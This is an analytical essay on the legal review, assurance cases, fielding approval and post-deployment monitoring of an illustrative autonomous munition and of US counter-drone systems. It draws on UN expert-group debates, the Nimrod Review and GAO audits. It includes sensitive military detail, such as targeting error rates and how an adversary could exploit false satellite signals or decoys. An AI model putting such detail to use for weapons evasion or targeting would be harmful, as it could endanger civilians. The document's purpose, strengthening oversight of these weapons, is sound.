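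| Condition | Test result or gap | Legal reason |
|---|---|---|
| Search only open farmland, in daylight, with visibility above 5 km and no snow | One error in 473 trucks; no trials over snow, at night or in fog | Distinction |
| Keep away from pipeline construction sites | 8 errors in 100 trucks carrying pipes | Distinction |
| Launch only if reconnaissance in the past hour has found a listed vehicle in the area | Without one, most identifications could be trucks | Verification of targets |
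| Exclude every parking place within 200 metres of an occupied building | No test shows that the munition can detect people indoors | Proportionality |
| Permit no attack after 5 minutes without satellite signals | The munition met its standard for up to 5 minutes, but not for 5 to 10 | Precautions |
| Do not launch where the enemy may send false satellite signals | No trials with false signals | Precautions |
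| Do not count the operator's abort switch as a precaution | Operators need 9 seconds and have 8 | Precautions |
| Do not launch where ground troops are closing in on the crews | No test shows that the munition can recognise surrender | Protection of people who surrender |
| Repeat the review if engineers retrain the software or change its threshold | The results apply only to the version and setting in the tests | All of the above |

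Excluding snow leaves little legal risk, but the condition on false satellite signals is weak because the enemy decides where to send them. The reviewer would do better to postpone approval for areas within reach of enemy transmitters until testers have shown that the munition detects false signals and stops attacking.

The munition's position module can enforce only a few of these conditions. Someone still has to draw the exclusion zones, check the date of the reconnaissance and know where friendly troops are. The conditions therefore have to appear in the statement of limits and in the operator's planning software, not only in the legal opinion.

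The reviewer can conclude that commanders could use the munition lawfully at a 1 percent error rate under these conditions. The officials who approve the weapon must still decide whether that rate is acceptable, and they can demand a lower one.

### What the UN expert group agreed and disputed

The expert group strengthened its text on legal reviews during 2026. Its December 2025 draft said that states "should" conduct them "in addition to their legal obligations" (GGE on LAWS). In a statement on 4 March, Stop Killer Robots (2026) objected that Article 36 already makes reviews a legal obligation. It wanted the quoted phrase removed so that the section could become the basis for binding rules. By September the draft used "must", qualified by a reference to each state's obligations under international law. The chair, Robert in den Bosch, had also changed the paragraph to match the exact wording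 of Article 36 at the request of several states, according to the United Nations transcript.

The paragraph, by then numbered 37, was still in the text on the last evening. Türkiye said on the record at the United Nations session that each state would conduct these reviews according to its own obligations, and that accepting the text did not mean accepting it as settled customary law. Ukraine had taken a different view two days earlier, calling weapons review an "emerging standard of international law" that the text could help develop. Delegates kept negotiating after Türkiye's statement, so only the adopted report has the final wording.

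#### Reviews of modified weapons

Delegates disagreed most directly about a clause on weapons that change after their first review. The draft required a review of any modification with a "substantial" effect on how a weapon identifies, selects and engages targets, or on its anticipated effects. Russia wanted to delete the clause, arguing that the ordinary duty to review already covers such changes. Pakistan replied in the same United Nations session that the clause matters more for autonomous systems than for any earlier weapon. In the afternoon session, Ukraine added that reviewing a new weapon and reviewing a modified one are different tasks.

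Russia's reading of the law is plausible, but the clause would still be useful because it identifies the functions that matter. An army can retrain the munition's software without any visible change, and might sincerely regard the result as the same weapon.

States also disagreed about how large a change should require a new review. Britain and Mozambique preferred "material" to "substantial", and the British delegate explained that lawyers who conduct reviews are more familiar with "material" as a standard. Neither word would settle a difficult case. If retraining raised the munition's false-identification rate from 1 percent to 1.5 percent, an army might call the change small, but it would put 50 percent more trucks at risk. A programme can avoid the argument by stating in advance which changes require a new review.

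#### The evidence for a review

The draft also called for states to test and evaluate their weapons. In den Bosch explained that delegates had worded this to favour simulations, to prevent battlefields from becoming testing grounds. Mexico, Australia and Ukraine wanted the simulations to be "realistic", while Britain suggested requiring them only "when necessary", since other methods can sometimes establish how a weapon performs. Utrecht University's delegation, which also spoke for the Asia-Pacific Institute for Law and Security, warned that the draft would allow tests in a few environments that differ from those of actual use, and proposed testing in "representative and anticipated" environments instead.

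Russia objected that the concepts of predictability, traceability and explainability were undefined. Pakistan considered them necessary because people can judge an attack in advance only if they can anticipate what the weapon will do, and can investigate it afterwards only if there is an intelligible record of it. The Utrecht delegation suggested a compromise that would have put the substance of each concept in the relevant paragraph, including a requirement to keep operational logs.

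Russia and the United States largely prevailed. The adopted version contains none of these terms, as Human Rights Watch reported. When In den Bosch presented the report to the United Nations a week later, he said that its measures are still based on a requirement that people can understand the weapon's use and anticipated effects. A reviewer could use that requirement to ask for much of the same evidence. Although the report does not mention design and development, parties to Additional Protocol I cannot start their reviews any later, because a non-binding report cannot narrow Article 36.

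### Criticisms of national reviews

Critics can point out that few states are known to review their weapons at all. The Lieber Institute article found limited evidence of reviews even for conventional weapons, compared with the number of parties to the protocol, and less for autonomous ones. Some states may review weapons without disclosing it, but outsiders cannot distinguish them from states that do no reviews. Sanders and Copeland (2020), in *Developing an approach to the legal review of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, considered reviews critical if states do them properly, but listed the lack of standard methods as a weakness.

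States have a stronger reason to keep the results secret, because an enemy who learned the conditions on the example munition would know to move its launchers at dusk, park them beside pipe carriers and transmit false satellite signals. Suppliers also want to protect their designs, and Türkiye insisted that nothing in the expert group's report required anyone to share source code or training data. These arguments justify withholding the conditions and the test results, but not who conducts reviews, what evidence the reviewer must see and whether a programme can overrule the reviewer's conclusion.

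Most proposals for greater openness therefore concern methods. The expert group's drafts encouraged states to share their practices voluntarily, with allowances for national security. Britain considered this the most valuable part of the draft paragraph because it could build confidence in the standards states apply. Australia has convened three meetings of experts since 2023, and government experts presented their national practices at the latest one. States could go further and review the same fictional weapon, as UNIDIR's scenarios would allow. If one state's lawyers approved a munition for use in villages and another's restricted it to empty farmland, both states would learn something about their methods without revealing a real weapon's faults. The exchange would not show whether either state follows its method when a real programme is late and over budget.

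Lawyers also depend on other people for technical evidence. A reviewer who receives only a brochure with a 99 percent accuracy figure may not know to ask how many trucks and launchers were in the test. The functional approach calls for experts from several disciplines, which helps if they can see the raw results and have enough time to study them. A short deadline, such as the US target of 10 days for legal reviews of counter-drone weapons, leaves little time to get the results or study them. If the evidence does not arrive, the reviewer should limit the approval to what the file supports, as with the munition and snow.

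The hardest criticism to answer is that states review their own weapons. The lawyer often works for the same ministry that wants the weapon, and no outside body checks the result. Governments reply that states must make the decision because they are responsible under international law for how their forces use weapons. Reuters reported that the United States and Russia favour national guidelines over binding international rules. Few armed forces would show a foreign inspector the error rates of a new munition.

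Responsibility gives a state some reason to review honestly, but that incentive is weak if nobody can establish afterwards why a weapon struck a truck. The logs that the Utrecht delegation proposed would strengthen the incentive. If the army kept the munition's logs with the reviewer's conditions, an investigator could tell whether the commander had ignored a condition, the software had performed worse than in its tests, or the reviewer had approved a use that nobody had tested.

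## Deciding on fielding and on when the approval ends

The officials who decide on fielding receive the legal reviewer's conditions, the hazard analysis, the test reports and the operator trial results. For the example munition, this could amount to thousands of pages, and officials with other weapons to consider will not read them all. They need an argument that links the evidence to the decision, a short record of what the weapon may do, and a list of the changes that will end their approval.

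### An assurance case for one claim

An assurance case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptable for a stated use in a stated environment. Its claims are statements that could be false, such as "the munition will not attack outside its area". The evidence for a claim can be a test result, an analysis or a service record. The argument explains why that evidence supports the claim, so that an official doesn't have to guess what each test report proves.

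Suppose the programme claims that no more than 1 flight in 4,000 will end in an armed attack outside the assigned area. Its engineers divide this into four smaller claims. (All figures for the munition in this section are illustrative.)

| Smaller claim | Argument | Evidence | Doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| The position module blocks every attack outside the stored limits | The module is simple, has its own processor and controls the firing circuit | Complete analysis of the code; trials at each limit; tests with random inputs | Both arming switches might stick closed |
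| The module has the target's correct position | It compares the satellite position with two independent estimates | Flights over surveyed points, including 5 minutes of jamming | No trials with false satellite signals |
| The stored boundary is the one the commander chose | The screen shows it on a map, and a second person confirms it | Exercises in which testers planted wrong coordinates | The second person may simply agree with the first |
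| The target stays inside the boundary during the dive | The munition attacks only stationary vehicles and turns away if one moves off | Flights against vehicles that drive away | The munition cannot turn away in the last 3 seconds |

These claims support the main one only if the munition has no fifth way to attack outside its area. The hazard analysis was a search for other ways, so it belongs in the case as evidence too.

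The engineers address the last doubt by increasing the margin inside the boundary from 150 to 180 metres, because a launcher moving at 10 metres a second covers at most 30 metres in 3 seconds.

They add up the remaining risks. False satellite signals affect 1 flight in 500, and the second navigation source misses 5 percent of those cases, so this risk is 1 flight in 10,000. An operator loads the wrong boundary on 1 flight in 100, and the second person overlooks 1 such mistake in 100, which adds another 1 in 10,000. A joint failure of the guidance software and the module adds 1 in a million. The total is about 1 in 5,000, which is within the claim.

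Two of these figures are weak. Nobody has flown the munition against false signals, so the 5 percent is a guess. The programme could support it with 59 trials if the munition detected the false signals every time. Until then, the claim should cover only areas beyond the reach of enemy transmitters. The other figure is weak because it depends on the second person checking the map independently. Someone who trusts the operator might overlook one mistake in five, which would raise the total risk to about 1 in 500, eight times what the programme claims.

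### The munition's statement of limits

Commanders and operators work from the statement of limits, not the assurance case. The programme submits the draft statement below for approval. In it, R 3.2 is the recognition software, P 1.4 the position module, G 2.0 the guidance software and L 1.1 the launcher's software.

| Limit | How enforced | Evidence | Remaining doubt | Owner | Version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
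| Listed launch and radar vehicles that score at least 0.80 | Recognition software | 1 error in 473 ordinary trucks | Kinds of truck absent from the tests | Chief engineer | R 3.2 |
| Area of up to 20 km²; targets at least 180 m inside the boundary | Position module | Trials at each limit; flights over surveyed points | Wrong boundary loaded before launch | Mission commander | P 1.4 |
| Search of 30 minutes, ending within 60 minutes of the last reconnaissance | Module's own clock | Trials at each limit | Wrong reconnaissance time entered | Operator | P 1.4 |
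| Five launches, then a new decision | Launcher stops releasing | Launcher tests | A fault common to all five | Mission commander | L 1.1 |
| A listed vehicle seen in the area in the past hour | Check before launch | Calculation: 90% of identifications correct with one vehicle present | The vehicle may have left | Intelligence officer | R 3.2 |
| Open farmland, daylight, visibility above 5 km, no snow | Operator's checklist | Flights over green crops and bare soil | Fog can form during the flight | Operator | R 3.2 |
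| Camera angle of 30 to 60 degrees | Guidance software | Flights at 30, 45 and 60 degrees | Untested combinations with traffic and light | Chief engineer | G 2.0, R 3.2 |
| No searches at pipeline construction sites | Exclusion zone in the module | 8 errors in 100 trucks carrying pipes | Such trucks also use ordinary roads | Intelligence officer | R 3.2, P 1.4 |
| No targets within 200 m of an occupied building | Exclusion zones in the module | None that the munition can detect people indoors | People may arrive after the last imagery | Mission commander | P 1.4 |
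| No attack after 5 minutes without satellite signals | Position module | Met the standard for 5 minutes, failed between 5 and 10 | Stronger vibration than in the tests | Chief engineer | P 1.4 |
| No launch within reach of false satellite signals | Check before launch | None | The enemy can move a transmitter | Intelligence officer | P 1.4 |
| No launch where ground troops are closing in on crews | Check before launch | None that the munition can recognise surrender | The front may move during the flight | Mission commander | All |
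| Operator's abort switch does not count as a safeguard | Not applicable | Operators need 9 seconds and have 8 | Not applicable | Training officer | All |

The owner is the person who must notice when a limit no longer holds, so the real document would give a name and a telephone number. A limit without an owner is a warning sign. For instance, if nobody can find out where the enemy's transmitters are, the rule against launching near them gives no protection.

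The version column prevents the common mistake of launching a munition with software that the statement does not cover. An army may own several hundred munitions that look identical in their boxes, some with recognition software R 3.2 and some with an older release. The launcher should read the version from each munition and block the release of any that is not covered.

### The approver's choices

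Suppose the officials will accept at most 0.05 expected false identifications per flight. The test found one error in 473 trucks, which supports an error rate below 1 percent. The munition observes an average of 8 trucks on a flight over 20 square kilometres, so the expected number of false identifications could be as high as 0.08 per flight, and the officials cannot approve the draft as it stands.

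They can refuse, which is the right answer if no useful mission fits within what tests have shown, for example if the army needs the munition only in winter. They can also narrow the authority to 12.5 square kilometres, which meets the limit of 0.05 without another test, but the army would then need more flights to search the same ground.

The army could keep the larger area if further testing showed that the munition's error rate was below 0.625 percent. A fresh test of 758 trucks with at most one error would support that. But a munition with a true rate of 0.2 percent, roughly what the first test suggests, would pass only about 55 percent of the time, so the army might prefer a longer test that allows more errors. Officials could approve 12.5 square kilometres now while testing for the larger area continues.

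An approval for a fixed period suits a weapon whose surroundings will change. If this approval expires on 31 October, it ends before the first snow even if everyone has forgotten the clause about snow. It can also expire during a battle, when the officials will be under pressure to renew it without reviewing any evidence. They should therefore decide at the outset what new evidence a renewal requires.

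The officials can also accept the risk in writing and approve the 20 square kilometres at 0.08. The US safety standard permits this for hazards that engineers have not removed. The document should state how large the risk is, what it would cost to reduce it, who will bear it and when the acceptance ends. Accepting the risk does not make the munition more accurate or override the law, so officials cannot use it to approve villages that the legal reviewer has excluded. Written acceptance works best when the people who bear a risk have some say in it, as test pilots do. The drivers of the civilian trucks have no say, which is a reason to apply a stricter standard than for a risk to the army's own equipment.

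### How assurance cases fail: the Nimrod Review

On 2 September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod, a reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after mid-air refuelling. All 14 people on board died. The British government appointed a barrister, Charles Haddon-Cave, to investigate, and he published *The Nimrod Review* in October 2009. He concluded that fuel had most probably overflowed during the refuelling and ignited on a hot-air duct. Design changes made decades earlier had created this danger.

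BAE Systems, the Nimrod's manufacturer, had prepared an assurance case for the aircraft's safety in the years before the fire. Haddon-Cave called it "a lamentable job from start to finish". Many of those involved assumed that an aircraft with 30 years of service was safe anyway, so they treated the case as paperwork. BAE Systems presented its work as finished although it had left about 40 percent of the hazards open and about 30 percent unclassified. QinetiQ, hired as independent adviser, supported the work without properly reading the reports. The ministry's project team had given the task to a relatively junior person with too little supervision.

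The Nimrod was a crewed aircraft with no autonomous weapons, but the same mistakes could easily occur in a safety case for the example munition. After 400 flights without a complaint, people might be tempted to assume that it was "safe anyway", even if all 400 were over empty fields. Haddon-Cave wanted safety cases to be shorter, clearer and renamed "risk cases". He reasoned that a safety case invites its authors to prove that a system is safe when they should be looking for ways it is not.

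#### Independent challenge, dissent and pass marks

Independent advisers are useful only if they check the claims themselves. For the munition, they should receive the raw test results and enough time to try to disprove each claim, and their contract should pay them the same whatever they find. A good first task would be to look for a fifth way the munition could attack outside the area. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025) describes an AI Ethics Advisory Panel that offers scrutiny and challenge on principles, policies and frameworks. Such a panel can improve the rules for all weapons, but someone else still has to check specific claims, such as the 5 percent figure for false signals.

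The approving officials should read any dissent in the dissenter's own words. Suppose a tester thinks that excluding pipeline sites is useless because pipe carriers drive everywhere. If the programme manager summarises this as "minor concerns about traffic", the officials cannot weigh the objection. The statement of limits should include the objection and the programme's reply side by side. The tester may be wrong, but if a munition later hits a pipe carrier, investigators can see who had been warned.

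The third safeguard is to fix pass marks in advance. In the operator trial, operators could miss up to 13 of 100 wrong targets and still pass. If they missed 15 and the programme quietly raised the limit to 15, the trial would show only that operators stop more than about 78 percent of wrong attacks, rather than 80 percent. Such changes get through because the difference is small. The officials can still decide that 78 percent is enough, provided the document records the original mark and the reason for moving it.

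### The counter-drone memorandum and the cost of delay

All these safeguards take time, and the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, has argued that the delay is dangerous. On 28 September 2026 he signed a memorandum on counter-drone systems, the guns, lasers, jammers and sensors that protect bases from small drones. The memorandum does not cover the example munition, but it does cover some autonomous guns. A supervised gun that defends a base against massed drone attack does not need the senior review, so the safety and legal reviews that the memorandum speeds up are among the most important checks left.

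The St. Kitts Nevis Observer, a Caribbean newspaper, carried what appears to be the department's press release. According to The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, and to a summary by ExecutiveGov, a trade news site, Hegseth ordered the following:

- Lawyers should generally finish their review of a counter-drone weapon within 10 days of receiving the necessary information.
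- A service may not repeat a safety review of the same system, configuration and use case unless a material change creates a new risk.
- Officials must use earlier approvals, test results and safety measures from other services and agencies to speed up comparable decisions.
- When tests indicate low or manageable risk, officials will issue interim, conditional or time-limited approvals.
- Commanders should weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using the system. Anyone who rejects a request must explain why in writing, and if no answer comes within 30 days, the requester notifies the secretary's office.

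The rejections go to Joint Interagency Task Force 401, which leads the Pentagon's counter-drone work. Vincent (2026) reported in *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits* that the task force will also keep a store of test data, common hazard assessments and approved safety measures. The memorandum leaves the rules on the operational use of these systems unchanged and, according to the release, does not authorise violations of law or compromises to public safety.

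Hegseth issued a corrected copy on 5 November. Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*, found that it removed the role of a deputy general counsel in helping to coordinate the reviews. Services now send completed legal reviews to the department's general counsel through the task force's own legal adviser. Officials must record any delay or denial as a "risk of inaction". The corrections Vincent described do not affect the 10 days or the reuse of approvals. The new route gives a larger role to a lawyer in the organisation responsible for fielding these weapons quickly, though this lawyer forwards the reviews and does not write them.

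#### Whether delay belongs in the calculation

Hegseth has a good point about incentives. An official who approves a gun that shoots down a friendly aircraft will face an inquiry, but one who delays approval for a year will probably not be blamed for the soldiers a drone kills in the meantime. Unauthorised drones have recently flown over US bases, including Fort McNair in Washington. Considering the harm that delay can cause corrects officials' bias toward waiting.

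The harm from delay should be estimated so that officials can compare it with other harms. Suppose a base expects 0.2 damaging drone attacks a month and a new gun would stop half of them. Another month of testing then allows an expected 0.1 additional attacks. Suppose also that there is a 5 percent chance that the gun has a fault that would cause four wrongful shots, and that the tests would find it. Testing then prevents an expected 0.2 wrongful shots. The extra month is worthwhile if a wrongful shot is at least as bad as a damaging drone attack. If the base instead expects one attack a month, the delay allows an expected 0.5 additional attacks, and the army should probably field the gun first, with tight limits, and test it while it is in use.

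The memorandum can push officials too far towards approval. The release requires a written rationale for a denial and mentions none for an approval, so an overworked official can finish a case faster by approving it. Requiring the same explanation for both would fix this with little extra work. The 10-day target also depends on who decides what information is necessary. If the lawyer can insist on error rates for each kind of object, the 10 days start when the tests are complete, but if the programme decides, they may start when the lawyer has only promotional material.

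The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) provides a partial outside check on counter-drone systems inside the United States. According to DefenseScoop's *Agencies agree to counter unauthorized drones without compromising civilian safety* (2026), five departments signed an agreement in November under which the FAA will assess the safety of proposed systems. Jamming can disrupt the navigation and communications of passing airliners. If the FAA thinks a system needs more safeguards, it can restrict the airspace. This protects air passengers without giving the FAA a veto over the weapon, but the agencies have not published the agreement's text. The agreement also does not protect civilians near bases abroad.

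#### When old evidence is good enough

Reusing evidence is often sensible. If another munition with the same arming switch has passed 2,000 tests at the same voltage and under stronger vibration, repeating those tests would waste money, because the switch works the same way over wheat as over snow.

Error rates are much harder to transfer. The munition's error rate is 8 percent for trucks carrying pipes and about 0.2 percent for other trucks, so a service that tested it in a region where 2 percent of trucks carry pipes would report an overall rate of about 0.4 percent. If a second service relied on this figure in an oil-producing region, where 30 percent of trucks carry pipes, its true rate would be about 2.5 percent, even though the software and the target were the same. The second service could have calculated this if the first had shared its results for each kind of truck instead of a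 single percentage.

Earlier evidence is therefore sound if the hardware, the software and any conditions that affect the result are the same, and if the new user can see the raw results. It becomes unsound once the enemy has had time to study the weapon. According to ExecutiveGov, officials must reuse documentation for commanders who face the "same threat", which is a weaker test. A jammer that proved harmless at a desert base could interfere with airliners at a base beside an international airport, even if both bases face the same model of drone.

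The rule against repeated safety reviews has a similar weakness. A software update changes the configuration and so seems to allow a new review, but the rule also refers to a material change that creates a new risk. Often nobody can tell whether an update creates a new risk until they test it.

### What ends an approval

A reassessment trigger is a change that suspends an approval until the programme has renewed the affected evidence. The programme should list the triggers before fielding, when the army does not yet depend on the weapon.

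| Trigger | Example for the munition | What the old evidence no longer supports |
|---|---|---|
| New version of the software | Retraining, a new threshold or a more compressed network | Error rates and detection rate |
| New sensor | A camera with a different lens | Everything that depends on the image, including the claimed camera angles |
| New target | A launcher model added to the list | Detection of that model, and confusion with similar trucks |
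| New theatre | A move from farmland to a region with oil fields | The mix of trucks, and so the overall error rate |
| New enemy tactic | Heated decoys, or false satellite signals where there were none | Decoy trials and position checks |
| Incident in service | An attack outside the area | Whichever claim the incident contradicts |

A trigger should end only the part of the approval that it affects. If the enemy starts to use heated decoys in one province, the commander there must stop using the weapon, but units elsewhere can continue until intelligence officers have reason to expect decoys in their areas too. Triggers that depend on noticing something about the enemy are the weakest, because the army may not learn of a new tactic until a weapon has hit a truck by mistake. Someone should therefore check reconnaissance reports every week for signs of new tactics.

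#### One software update

Suppose the supplier retrains the recognition software on pictures of pipe carriers and delivers it as R 3.3. The programme reviews its evidence and decides what to reopen.

| Evidence | Reopen? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Data audit | Yes | The new pictures may carry wrong labels or overlap with the test images |
| Detection rate and errors on ordinary trucks | Yes, in full | Retraining can change any classification |
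| Errors on pipe carriers | Yes | The supplier made the update to change this result |
| Decision threshold | Yes | A score of 0.80 may now correspond to a different error rate |
| Tests on the munition's electronics | Yes | Compression and processing time may differ |
| Flights in combined conditions | Yes, for the approved conditions | The new software may respond differently to light and angle |
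| Decoy trials | Yes, with new decoys | Engineers may have trained the software on the old ones |
| Operator trial | In part | The new version will make different mistakes |
| Accuracy of the target's position | Short repeat | The munition calculates it from the point that the software marks in the image |
| Position module, arming switches, self-disarming | No | Separate hardware and unchanged code |
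| Legal review | Yes | The reviewer approved only the tested version |

In the trials, R 3.3 misidentified 1 pipe carrier in 100, where R 3.2 had misidentified 8, so the update did what the supplier promised. But it also misidentified 6 of 473 ordinary trucks, compared with 1 before, and the pass mark allows only 1. In traffic where a tenth of the trucks carry pipes, the overall misidentification rate would rise from about 1.0 to 1.2 percent. If the programme had repeated only the pipe-carrier trials, it would have recorded an improvement and fielded a worse munition. The sensible decision is to send R 3.3 back and keep R 3.2 in service with its existing limits.

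This work is expensive if updates come often. Courtney's *The AI Acquisition Nexus* lists a 30-day "AI Model Parity" requirement among the demands in Hegseth's January 2026 memorandum on AI. If a programme had to adopt a new model every month, the test on ordinary trucks alone would require 5,676 trials a year. The programme could instead test several updates together, or automate the tests that use stored images and reserve live flights for versions that do well on them. The position module does not need new models, which is another reason to keep it separate.

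### GAO's review of ten Pentagon AI projects

Triggers only work if someone monitors the weapon after fielding, and some Pentagon teams do not know whether anyone will. In *Artificial Intelligence*, published on 14 October 2026, the congressional auditor GAO examined how the Pentagon applies six tenets for responsible AI that the deputy defence secretary set in 2021. The Pentagon had counted 378 uses of AI by February 2026, and GAO looked at a small selection that included automatic target recognition and AI agents.

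KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, a story from the US public broadcaster NPR, reported answers from ten officials, each working on a different project. Three did not know whether their project would be monitored continuously after deployment. Four said their project's requirements were not aligned with the tenets. Six said their teams had identified risks in using their project in an operational environment.

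The six answers are the least worrying, since a team that builds targeting software and finds no risks has probably not looked hard. The three matter more, because if the example munition were among them, its commander might never learn that the enemy's decoys had changed. Still, ten officials are a small sample, some of the projects were at an early stage, and not all were weapons. Most teams had taken at least initial steps to follow the tenets, which are guidance. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, told NPR that the tenets come from a memo, not a department instruction.

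The office that should help these teams is small. Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026) reported that the Responsible AI Division had filled three of its ten posts by February, and that 29 of the 64 tasks in the department's 2022 plan were incomplete in April. The council in which the services discuss such problems did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. ExecutiveGov's *GAO Urges Pentagon to Fix Responsible AI Council, Staffing* cited differing interpretations of the guidance as an example of a problem the council could resolve. The Pentagon agreed to write a charter for the council and to address the staffing, but had done neither by 22 October. That was only eight days after the report, so the delay means little. It is more informative that officials had told GAO they were unlikely to fill the posts during a reorganisation.

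The same reorganisation affects the division's independence. According to GAO, the Pentagon's chief AI office, which contains the division, moved in August 2025 from reporting to the deputy secretary to reporting to the under secretary for research. The bill by Senators Coons and Reed would have that under secretary approve autonomous weapons. The specialists in responsible use would then work for the person whose decisions they might need to question.

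Hegseth argued in January that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the impacts of imperfect alignment". In its 2022 plan, the Pentagon argued instead that responsible AI speeds up adoption by overcoming soldiers' hesitation. Each view can be right for different systems. A soldier can switch off an unreliable document search after losing an afternoon's work, but a munition that hits a lorry by mistake cannot be recalled, and units that have seen this happen may refuse to launch another.

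### Reporting incidents

Some faults will appear only in service, so units need a way to share reports of them. If the Senate committee's draft of the defence act becomes law, the repository it proposes would collect such reports. The counter-drone task force's new store is a partial model, but Hegseth did not list failures in service among its contents. The need extends beyond weapons. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions*, which sampled 13 government purchases of AI, concluded that sharing knowledge can help agencies apply lessons learned.

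Near misses are the most valuable entries because they are more common than disasters. If an operator aborts a mistaken dive at a truck, the software has made the same error as if the weapon had hit it. Each report should give the software version, location, lighting, camera angle, score, recorded images and the operator's action. It should also give the number of flights and of trucks observed, because ten errors in 50 flights would be alarming, while ten in 5,000 would be far better than the approval assumed.

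With those totals, the officials can base the triggers on counts in the repository. If the limit is an expected 0.05 false identifications per flight, a munition exactly at the limit would produce about 5 in 100 flights. The officials might suspend the approval at 10, which such a munition would reach by chance about 3 percent of the time. One armed attack outside the area is enough to suspend it. If the claimed rate of 1 in 4,000 were true, the chance of such an attack in 100 flights would be about 2.5 percent, so a single case would be strong evidence against the claim.

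Units may hide near misses if reporting them leads to punishment, which is why aviation authorities have long protected pilots who report their own mistakes. Secrecy is a harder problem. A complete list of what fools the munition would be very useful to an enemy, so access has to be limited, but the testers, the legal reviewer and other units with the same munition all need it.

The example munition also destroys its own records when it strikes. The operator's station has the images and scores if the data link works, but if the enemy has jammed the link, only a wreck survives, which someone may photograph days later. The repository would then lack the flights that no operator watched, and an error rate calculated from it would describe only the supervised ones. The army could have the munition send its last images in a short burst before impact, although jamming may stop that too. Otherwise,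 the army has to send a reconnaissance drone after a sample of the unsupervised flights and count what they hit.
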